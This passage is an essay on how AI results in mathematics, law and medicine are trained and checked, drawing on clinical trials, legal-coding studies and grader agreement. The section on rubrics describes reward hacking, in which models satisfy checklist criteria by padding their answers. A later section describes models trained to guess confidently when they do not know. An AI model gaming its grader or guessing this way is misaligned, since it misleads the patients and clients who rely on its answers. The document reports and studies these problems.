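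An experiment from October 2026 shows the scale of training that automatic scoring allows. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two mid-sized models on 48,000 mathematics problems. At each step, the model received 512 problems and wrote 16 solutions to each. A program scored the solutions, and training made the model more likely to write what had appeared in the better ones. After 200 steps, the program had scored about 1.6 million solutions. A lawyer grading that many legal briefs, at ten minutes each, would need more than 130 working years.

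A program that grades only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. A proof checker such as Lean is much stricter.

Checking also helps after training, when people use the model. If a model has probability *R* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *R*)^*N*. If *R* is 1 per cent and *N* is 1,000, that chance is more than 99.99 per cent. Before any training, one of the models that Cheng and colleagues used solved 3.8 per cent of problems in a planning puzzle called BoxNet at the first attempt, and 34 per cent within 1,024 attempts. The extra successes are useful only if someone can tell them from the failures. A mathematician can do this automatically with a proof checker, but a law firm with 1,024 draft briefs would have to read them.

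### Grading by rubric

Where no program can check the answer, companies can use a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training signal for medicine and science. Each question gets its own list of 7 to 20 criteria, and each criterion has a weight. A second AI model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

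*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The paper gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a serious mistake 0.9. In an invented example, someone with chest pain asks for advice. A good answer tells the person to call an ambulance (essential), asks about other symptoms (important), uses plain words (optional) and doesn't suggest waiting until morning (a mistake to avoid). An answer that does everything except ask about other symptoms scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion, "the answer is correct", which a program can test.

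Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained a small model in several ways on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested each version on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| AI judge's overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
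| AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

In the three rubric rows, the judge saw the criteria but gave one overall mark, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. Surprisingly, AI-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' own, provided the AI system had a good answer to work from. A rubric written without one added almost nothing to a plain comparison with a reference answer. So experts still have to supply knowledge, but a written answer may be enough, and hospitals and law firms have plenty of those.

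These scores are low in absolute terms because the model was small. OpenAI's o3, now several generations old, scored 60 per cent on HealthBench when the company introduced the benchmark in May 2025.

The weakness of rubrics is that a model can learn to satisfy the list without giving better advice. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied the problem with a set of custom rubrics and then repeated the analysis on HealthBench. The same patterns appeared there in a weaker form. About 90 per cent of the custom criteria, and 76 per cent of HealthBench's, asked for something to be present in the answer. The paper suggests that HealthBench's better balance explains the weaker effect. This makes sense, because a model graded mostly on what it includes can do well by including more, whereas a good doctor or lawyer also knows what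 to leave out. A proof checker gives no credit for padding. (How far experts, or AI judges, agree about such answers is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

### How far the gains travel

The evidence is mixed on whether training a model on mathematics makes it better at other subjects. If it made the model better at everything, rubrics would be unnecessary. Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had failed to carry their gains to other subjects. The training method mattered a lot. They trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, some by imitating a stronger model's written solutions and one by reinforcement learning. On a set of medical exam questions, the copies trained by imitation fell from 37.6 per cent to about 35, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning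 rose to 40.2 per cent.

That is a real but small transfer from mathematics to medicine. The same copy went from 13.0 to 55.7 per cent on a mathematics competition. It gained 15 points on hard science questions and 11 on programming, which suggests that training on mathematics helps most with subjects that resemble it. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found limited gains outside mathematics, and *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) cites two earlier projects that found mathematics alone insufficient for general reasoning.

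Cheng and colleagues trained on problems from the same collection and found that even the direction of the effect can change. A Qwen model and a Gemma model received identical mathematics training, and on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model tries first. Suppose *S* is the set of strategies that training favours most on problems resembling the new one, and *M* is the set that would work on the new problem. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the trained model picks a working strategy with probability

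π₀(*S* ∩ *M*) / π₀(*S*)

where π₀ is the probability that the model gave to those strategies before training.

In an invented example, a model facing a contract dispute deduces the answer from definitions 50 per cent of the time, works through every possible case 30 per cent of the time, and weighs conflicting precedents 20 per cent of the time. Mathematics training then removes the third approach and leaves the first two in the same proportion. The chance of choosing the right approach rises from 50 per cent to 62.5 per cent (50/80) if the dispute depends on a definition, but falls from 20 per cent to zero if it depends on precedents. Real models are less extreme. In 16 attempts per question, the trained Qwen model used 2.66 different strategies on average, down from 3.24 before training, and about one answer in eight used a strategy that had not appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts.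 Still, the theorem shows how a model could get better at mathematics and worse at some kinds of legal argument.

The most useful experiment for premise 2 separates the problems a model practises on from the way its answers are scored. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a small model on mathematics and another on ordinary chat requests. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model, an AI system trained on human preferences, scored the chat answers. The two versions scored almost the same on a standard mathematics test, with 79.8 and 79.2 per cent. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, the mathematics version scored 29.9 per cent and the chat version 61.2. A third model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3 per cent, about the same as the mathematics version.

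Yin and colleagues conclude that training on checkable problems leaves open-ended quality far behind, which may be slightly too strong. The untrained model scored only 4.3 per cent on AlpacaEval, so mathematics training produced nearly half of the possible gain there, and about 70 per cent on a second open-ended test. AI judges also graded both tests, and a judge's preference for an answer doesn't show that it is legally or medically sound. Still, the asymmetry is striking, and other studies support it. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), practice in any of four subjects raised a model's mathematics score by about 20 points, while its logic and puzzle scores hardly improved without practice in those subjects. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of legal models, reports that reinforcement learning on legal data alone unexpectedly improved general reasoning.

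A model's skill at mathematics therefore seems unusually easy to improve, whatever the model is trained on. That weakens Andrew Sutherland's suggestion that mathematics stands in for almost any activity requiring intelligence. A company that wants a good legal model should expect to train it on legal work.

All the controlled experiments above used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading systems, and deliberately restricted the training data. Commercial developers can train on more than mathematics and have no reason not to. The experiments show that success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in law or medicine, but direct evidence from those fields is a better guide to what the leading systems can do.

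### Diagnosis on paper

The most impressive medical result comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case in stages, as a doctor would. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" that runs a simulated panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, looks at the results and revises its list of possible diagnoses. *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026.

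The main test, described in the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), used 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with little information, and a separate language model reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI system asks for it. This is much more realistic than an exam question that lists all the relevant symptoms, because much of the skill in diagnosis is knowing what to ask.

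MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of cases. Doctors scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The system's advantage over doctors who could look things up was therefore a little more than twofold, smaller than the fourfold advantage over experienced physicians claimed in the preprint.

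Even that comparison puts the doctors at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not test. Journals also publish cases like these because they are unusual, so the second set, from an emergency department, is more informative about ordinary practice. On those cases MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent, a smaller gap than on the journal cases but still a large one.

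Much of the system's performance comes from the underlying models. In the preprint, Microsoft's orchestrator added an average of 11 percentage points to the score of each model tested with it. The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026). OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so the published score probably understates what the same method could now do.

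In an earlier study, published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, the charts of 76 emergency patients whom the hospital had already treated. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) explains. At the earliest point, when doctors know least, the model was right or very close in 67 per cent of cases. The doctors were right or very close in 50 to 55 per cent, according to Rock-Torcivia's *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (2026).

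Together, these two studies are strong evidence that AI systems can diagnose from written information better than a general physician can. But both studies needed a known diagnosis to mark the answers against, so they tested the part of medicine most like a mathematics problem whose single correct answer is already known. Neither study measured whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans further research at Beth Israel, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently.

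### What happened in the Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI on a much larger number of patients. Its clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship, and they see everyone from babies with fevers to adults with high blood pressure. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which reads the notes as the clinician types them but leaves every decision to the clinician. A green light means the tool has found no problem, yellow means the clinician may want to look at its advice, and red means the clinician must read a warning before continuing.

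Penda and OpenAI reported the first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), in July 2025. It compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the notes and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The clinicians who used it also seem to have learned from it, as the share of their visits that initially set off a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent during the study. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent of the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

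Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether AI Consult affected patients' health, in a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 per cent).

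The raw figures slightly favour the clinicians without AI, but the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and only 401 saw one without. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase, so the trial did not show a benefit. It also can't rule out a useful benefit, because few treatments failed in either group.

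The notes did improve when clinicians had AI Consult. Across 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers found the diagnosis appropriate were about 70 per cent higher, as were the odds for the treatment plan. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), the announcement by NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centres involved, leads with this improvement. Yet the trial found no clear difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure, and the better notes may partly reflect better record-keeping.

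The effect may also have been weak because clinicians often ignored good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts examine 1,000 red warnings, and the experts rated about 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in under a fifth of cases. The experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified 72 per cent of the time.

The Penda results don't contradict Microsoft's. MAI-DxO worked alone on cases that generalists usually get wrong, while AI Consult advised clinicians whose patients mostly recovered anyway. Penda had also chosen GPT-4o, a fast model that was already behind the best available, because clinicians would not wait for a slower one. The trial is a reason not to infer a health benefit from a benchmark score, but it is weak evidence of how well a 2026 model would treat patients by itself.

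### Lawyers, students and legal research tools

Legal work is harder to score than medical work because most questions worth paying a lawyer for have no equivalent of a confirmed diagnosis, so other lawyers have to grade the answers.

The best-known trials of AI in legal work have used law students. An early one, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz in 2023, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly. Schwarcz and colleagues tested better tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They randomly assigned upper-level students to complete six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal research tool), or without AI. Both tools improved quality as well as speed. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview and 38 to 115 per cent with Vincent.

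The students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also introduced some invented material. Those who used Vincent, which looks up legal sources before it answers, introduced no more invented material than students who had no AI. A general model that reasons well can therefore help with legal analysis, but its accuracy about the law depends partly on having the right documents.

AI tools that look up sources still make mistakes. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two big American legal publishers, gave false or misleadingly sourced answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of questions. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave legal research questions to four AI products, including ChatGPT, and to a group of lawyers. The products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall,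 and the lawyers scored 69. The two tests used different products and questions, so they can't show how fast the tools improved. But the second test shows why an error rate for AI means little unless it is compared with the error rate for lawyers.

Models did worse on harder questions. For *PRBench* (2025), Akyürek and colleagues asked professionals to write realistic problems in law and finance, with detailed rubrics for grading the answers. The best of 20 models earned only 37 per cent of the available credit on the hardest legal problems. All these tests predate the models that solved the famous mathematics problems of 2026. A score from late 2025 is a poor guide to how models will perform at the end of 2026, since the best score on another test of professional work rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

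### Uneven ability

That other test is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that human professionals have already done for pay, such as architectural drawings and video animation, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

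GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems set by professional mathematicians, yet on the index its work fell short of a competent freelancer's four times out of five. The index contains little that resembles legal or medical practice, so it doesn't measure how well AI performs in those fields. It is still good evidence that mathematical skill doesn't imply general professional skill, though it is little evidence that the gap will last.

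Guessing is a more direct worry for lawyers and doctors. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance when they can't answer a factual question correctly. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October the figure was 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. If a model with a rate of 59 per cent knew the answers to 90 questions out of 100, it would get about six wrong and admit ignorance on the other four.

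Verifiable rewards may encourage this habit. Under simple right-or-wrong grading, a wrong guess scores the same as an honest "I don't know", and a guess might be right. One of the automatic graders that Yin and colleagues used gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and minus 0.5 for a response with no final answer, so a model did better by guessing wrongly than by declining to answer. Guessing does little harm in mathematics, where a checker can reject the bad guesses, but a patient who receives a confident guess about a drug interaction has no such protection. The large differences between models suggest that developers can train the habit away, although a model that rarely guesses may also know less.

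### Two ways to read the evidence

One possible explanation is that mathematics leads because programs can check it, and law and medicine will lag until they have something similar. The training experiments support this, as does the pattern in medicine, where the strongest results are on cases with a known diagnosis and the weakest are on patients' health. If this is right, AI systems should first get very good at tasks with a definite answer, such as naming a disease or finding a precedent. They should be slower to learn when not to treat a frail patient, or which of two reasonable arguments a particular judge will accept.

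Law and medicine need not lag behind mathematics for long, since developers already use rubrics and reward models to train small models on open-ended work. The more serious limit is that both methods depend on someone's judgement of what a good answer looks like. A model trained this way can match the experts who wrote the criteria, and may become more consistent than they are, but the criteria seem unlikely to reward an argument that those experts failed to appreciate. A model trained with a proof checker can go beyond every living mathematician, because the checker accepts a valid proof whether or not anyone understands it.

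The other reading is that it might not matter much if AI lags at the frontier of law or medicine, because most of what lawyers and doctors do requires no discovery. In the Penda trial, 60 per cent of patients had a fever or an infection, and the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes. A lawyer needs no more originality to draft a standard lease or handle an uncontested divorce. An AI system could take over much of this work without ever doing anything as hard as proving a new theorem.

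This reading overlooks that even easy, routine cases require very high reliability, which guessing undermines. A mathematician can discard a system's 999 failures and keep its one success, but a clinic can't disregard harm to one patient in 1,000. In the Penda trial, experts judged 42 of the 1,000 red warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. That rate is tolerable when a clinician can overrule the advice, but it would be alarming if the software acted alone. The warnings came from the visits the software flagged as most concerning, so the rate over all visits could be quite different.

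The second reading seems the better guide to where most AI results in law and medicine will come from, and the first to where they will be brilliant. Premise 2 is therefore close to true for diagnosis from written records and plausible for much everyday legal work, but nobody has shown it for original legal argument or for the whole care of a patient. Even so, reviewers could struggle with the volume of results. A theorem needs to be proved only once, but every tenant in a dispute needs a separate letter and every patient a separate prescription. A system no better than an average solicitor or family doctor could produce more of these in a day than the whole profession could read.

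## Ways of checking a result: proof, sources, expert opinion and outcomes

Nobody would need to read all those letters and prescriptions if an easier check could catch the bad ones. Mathematicians had such a check in Lean. Lawyers and doctors can try something similar by writing their rules as code. They can also look up the sources behind a result, ask other experts about it, or wait for the outcome. Each method catches errors that the others miss, but none can verify a brief or a diagnosis in quite the way Lean verifies a proof.

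### Statutes as code

Some law is close to arithmetic. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes tax, family benefits and pension rules as "algorithms in disguise". It presents a programming language, also called Catala, designed for lawyers and programmers to turn such rules into code together.

Their main example is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. The general rule covers people who have owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the past five years. A later paragraph caps the exempt profit at $250,000. The next one raises the cap to $500,000 for many married couples, and another gives a widow or widower the higher cap for two years after their spouse's death. A programmer who stopped reading after the general rule would miss the cap.

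Catala copies this pattern of a general rule followed by exceptions. The program uses the general rule unless an exception applies, in which case it uses the exception. If two exceptions apply at once, the program reports a conflict. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) treats such a conflict as a sign that the statute is ambiguous.

When Merigoux and colleagues wrote the French family benefits in Catala, they found a bug in the official software. The French tax administration has since coded parts of its tax law in the language, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018. The method would also suit filing deadlines, which a program can calculate. Heydari and Leowald cite figures from Oregon's malpractice insurer for lawyers that attribute 28 per cent of claims to missed deadlines.

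A program like this shows that an answer follows from the rules as coded, but not that the code matches the law. Kevin Buzzard raises a similar question about whether a formal statement in Lean means what the paper means. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, tested this on the Korean rules that decide whether a company counts as small or medium-sized. Bae compared a program's answers with 10,901 annual statements in which listed companies gave their own status. They agreed 83 to 86 per cent of the time, rising to 89 or 90 per cent once Bae added one transitional clause, which let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. The clause is in the notes at the end of an amending decree, so someone could code the main text correctly and still misclassify these companies.

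Bae also points out that researchers usually grade such programs against answers written by someone who read the same law. If that person and the programmer misread the law in the same way, the program's wrong answers are marked correct.

Coding legal text into formal logic is also slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal figures of four or five pages a day for an experienced coder. AI systems can now write the first draft, but someone still has to check it against the statute.

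### Words that resist coding

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial. Hart called this feature of legal language open texture, and a lot of important law has it.

"Reasonable" is the standard example of a legal term that requires judgment. A shop may have to compensate a customer who slips on a spill if it failed to clean it up within a reasonable time. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) explains that the court has to judge how the shop ought to have behaved, and that the answer varies with the circumstances. Knowing how long shops take on average wouldn't settle the case. Legislators often choose such words on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes "reasonable" and "fair" as ways of giving courts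 discretion, so a programmer who replaced "reasonable time" with "ten minutes" would be changing the law.

Bae gives an example from Germany, where a hospital may perform certain operations only if it expects to do enough of them. Health insurers can reject its forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Among hospital sites below the threshold with no exemption, 34 per cent still got permission for 2021 and 64 per cent for 2022. The wording of the standard hadn't changed, although hospitals could cite the pandemic in their forecasts for 2022. A program can compare the number of operations with the threshold, but it can't decide whether a doubt is substantial. A program that approved every hospital would have matched the insurers' decisions 92 per cent of the time, more often than any version of the threshold rule that Bae tried, but it would have missed every refusal.

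One way round the problem is to code the structure of a rule and leave the difficult words as yes-or-no questions. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, did this for a Dutch rule that lets an insolvency practitioner undo a bankrupt company's transactions. Suppose a director sells himself the company car months before the bankruptcy and pays by cancelling a debt that the company supposedly owes him. The practitioner can undo the sale if, among other things, it was voluntary, it harmed the creditors, and both sides knew or should have known that it would. An AI model answers these questions after reading similar judgments, and a program written in the Catala language combines the answers. In ten test cases, the system had most trouble deciding what each side knew. A wrong answer from the AI model can make the result wrong even if the formal part is flawless.

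Heydari and Leowald are more optimistic, arguing that courts gradually settle the meaning of open words. If a court bans mopeds from the park because they are fast and dangerous, the same reason covers a motor scooter. But an ambulance raises a consideration the moped case didn't address, so the next court is free to decide either way. Precedent helps most with disputes that resemble old ones, and somebody still has to judge whether they are similar enough.

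Heydari and Leowald also propose checking whether an argument covers every step that a legal test requires. For example, US courts consider five factors when deciding whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. A program could confirm that a brief discusses all five, but not that it is right about any of them. This would be a useful check on a careless brief, but they haven't yet tested their design against other legal AI systems.

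### Clinical guidelines as executable rules

Doctors have also tried for decades to turn clinical guidelines into rules a computer can apply. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) traces this work back to early systems such as Arden Syntax and PROforma, which applied hand-written rules to structured patient data.

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to turn a clinical guideline into a computer program. The guideline, on pancreatic cancer, came from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for England and Wales. Many of NICE's recommendations have an if–then form, such as offering a particular CT scan if someone has obstructive jaundice. The model produced 40 rules, which the researchers ran on 20 invented patients. On average, 89 per cent of the program's recommendations were correct,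 and it made 77 per cent of the recommendations it should have made.

Most faulty rules left out a detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also made errors in the order of events, for instance when a patient needs a scan before surgeons drain the bile duct. Some recommendations had no rule because they concerned the health service rather than a patient.

Medicine also uses terms as vague as "reasonable". *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics* examines official warnings about who should not take a drug, and gives the example of "impaired renal function" with no cut-off. Two doctors could disagree about whether that warning applies to a patient. Vague wording affects medical practice as well as programming. A study cited in *Developing clinical practice guidelines* found that Dutch family doctors followed vague recommendations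 35 per cent of the time and clear ones 67 per cent.

Guideline writers can often fix this more easily than legislators can. If there is good evidence about the level of kidney function at which a drug becomes dangerous, they can state that level. Without such evidence, a precise cut-off would hide the uncertainty. Checking a decision against even a perfectly coded guideline can show only that the decision follows the guideline, which may be wrong for a patient with three other diseases.

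### Looking up the sources

A legal citation can fail because the case does not exist, does not support the point, or is no longer good law.

A program can look up every case in a brief within seconds. Checking whether a case supports the point it is cited for takes longer, because a quotation can be accurate and still come from a dissent or a passage about something else. Someone has to read the decision, or trust an AI model to read it.

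The last check is to look at what happened afterwards. In 1992 a US appeals court held in *DiGiovanni v. Traylor Bros.* that a construction platform was not a "vessel". An appeals court later relied on that decision in a case about a dredge, but the Supreme Court reversed that later ruling in 2005 and held that the dredge was a vessel. A lawyer who relied on *DiGiovanni* today could cite a real case, quote it perfectly and still mislead the court. Lawyers use services called citators, which list later decisions and flag the ones that overrule a case. They still have to interpret the flag, since a court may reject one part of a decision without rejecting the rest.

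Statutes raise the same problem. Korea's official database still shows the transitional clause that Bae studied, years after it stopped having effect. The US tax authority publishes each year's income tax amounts the previous autumn, so a search for the newest document can return next year's figures. When Bae applied the previous year's law to 2,000 invented tax returns, the tax changed by at least 1 per cent on half of them.

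Doctors can likewise look up a study in a medical database and read it to see whether it supports the claim for patients like theirs. It is harder to tell whether the finding still holds, because medicine has no court that can overrule a study. Journals retract papers for fraud or serious error, but most outdated findings stay in print. In the 1990s, many doctors prescribed hormone replacement therapy partly to protect women's hearts, because observational studies suggested that it did. A large randomised trial contradicted this in 2002, but the earlier papers were genuine and nobody had reason to retract them.

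Checking sources takes little effort and catches some embarrassing errors. But it can't reveal a case or study that the author left out, and it is little use for a diagnosis based on a scan.

### How far experts agree

When no program or database can settle a question, people usually ask experts. Their verdict is more convincing if they reach it independently, but the raw rate of agreement can mislead. Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the work.

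Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers each approve 70 per cent of an AI system's outputs and agree on 80 per cent. By chance, both would approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, so *p*ₑ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Out of 100 outputs, they both approve 60, both reject 20 and split on the other 20. So 40 outputs are rejected by at least one reviewer, and half of those are approved by the other.

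Kappa falls sharply when nearly all the outputs are good. If each reviewer approves 95 per cent of outputs and they agree on 92 per cent, kappa is only 0.16, because chance alone would produce 90.5 per cent agreement. This matters for AI results because review depends more on agreement about a few bad outputs as a system improves.

Real doctors' level of agreement can be similar to that of the reviewers in the first example. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the HealthBench medical test, physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria. Across 911 criteria that they judged in common, their kappa was 0.51. The three clinicians who compared Gupta's coded rules with the original guidelines had a narrower task and agreed more, with kappas between 0.72 and 0.86.

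Similar figures for lawyers are scarce. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into formal rules. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3 per cent matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a common set of terms, 10 to 30 per cent of the rules matched exactly and 26 to 53 per cent matched in meaning. These are raw percentages, so they can't be compared directly with the doctors' kappas. Two lawyers might also code a rule differently yet give a client the same advice. Still, the results suggest that legal experts can read the same text in quite different ways.

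Bae's study had a much easier task. Bae and an undergraduate separately recorded whether companies had described themselves as small or medium-sized, and their kappa was 0.99 on the statements that both could classify. Agreement seems to depend heavily on the question. Reviewers of a brief would probably agree about whether it quotes a contract correctly, but much less about whether its main argument is good.

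High agreement doesn't make experts right, either. Two doctors who learned the same outdated treatment will approve it together, with a kappa of 1.

### AI graders in Rwanda

Experts are also expensive, so researchers have tried using AI models as graders. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five of them on answers to simulated requests for clinical advice from Rwandan community health workers. The answers came from both AI models and local clinicians.

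Six doctors from Butaro District Hospital rated about 3,000 answers on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. Two doctors scored each answer from 1 to 5 and then discussed any scores that differed by more than a point. The AI graders used the same criteria. An AI grader counted as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if its expected score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs.

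The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, managed this on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 graded too harshly on eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded too leniently on eight. Combining several models into a weighted "jury" raised the best result to five criteria. On demographic bias, every AI grader gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the doctors saw problems in some of the answers.

The AI graders agreed with each other more than the doctors did. The average kappa was 0.53 between two AI graders, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.22 between an AI grader and a doctor. The doctors' kappa was low even after they had discussed their differences. This could be because most answers deserve a 4 or a 5, in which case one-point differences are enough to keep kappa low.

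Both groups had preferences that might distort their scores. Most of the AI graders favoured longer answers much more strongly than the doctors did, while the doctors favoured answers written by other clinicians. The doctors' preference may be bias, as Williams and colleagues treat it, or the doctors may have noticed something useful in their colleagues' answers that the AI graders missed. There is no way to tell from the study, because its only standard of correctness was the doctors' own consensus. For the same reason, some of the AI graders' failures may have been cases where the doctors were wrong.

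*JHealthBench-L* is more encouraging, because its best AI grader had a kappa of 0.70 with a reference standard that physicians had settled by further review. This can't be fairly compared with the individual physicians' 0.51, because two people who each make mistakes will disagree with each other more than either disagrees with a settled answer. The type of question probably matters too. HealthBench graders decide whether an answer meets a specific criterion, while graders in the Rwandan study gave general ratings out of five.

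The Rwandan study used models from 2025 with simple instructions, so newer ones may do better. The doctors earned about $9.17 for each answer they rated, while the most expensive AI grader cost about 12 cents. At that price, even an imperfect grader could be worth using to pick out the answers that a doctor should read.

### Waiting for the outcome

Medicine can check a result without relying on anyone's opinion of the work, by seeing what happens to patients. But it is hard to know what would have happened to them without the new method. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning patients at random to get the new method or not. If the groups are large, they should be similar in other respects, so a later difference between them probably comes from the method.

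The MASAI trial tested AI in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists spot possible cancers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and the radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports.

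Finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. If AI support were making radiologists miss dangerous tumours, more interval cancers should appear.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Among nearly 106,000 women, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

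The researchers had set a more modest test in advance. AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The upper limit was 18 per cent, so it passed. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5 per cent against 73.8, and was equally good at clearing healthy women.

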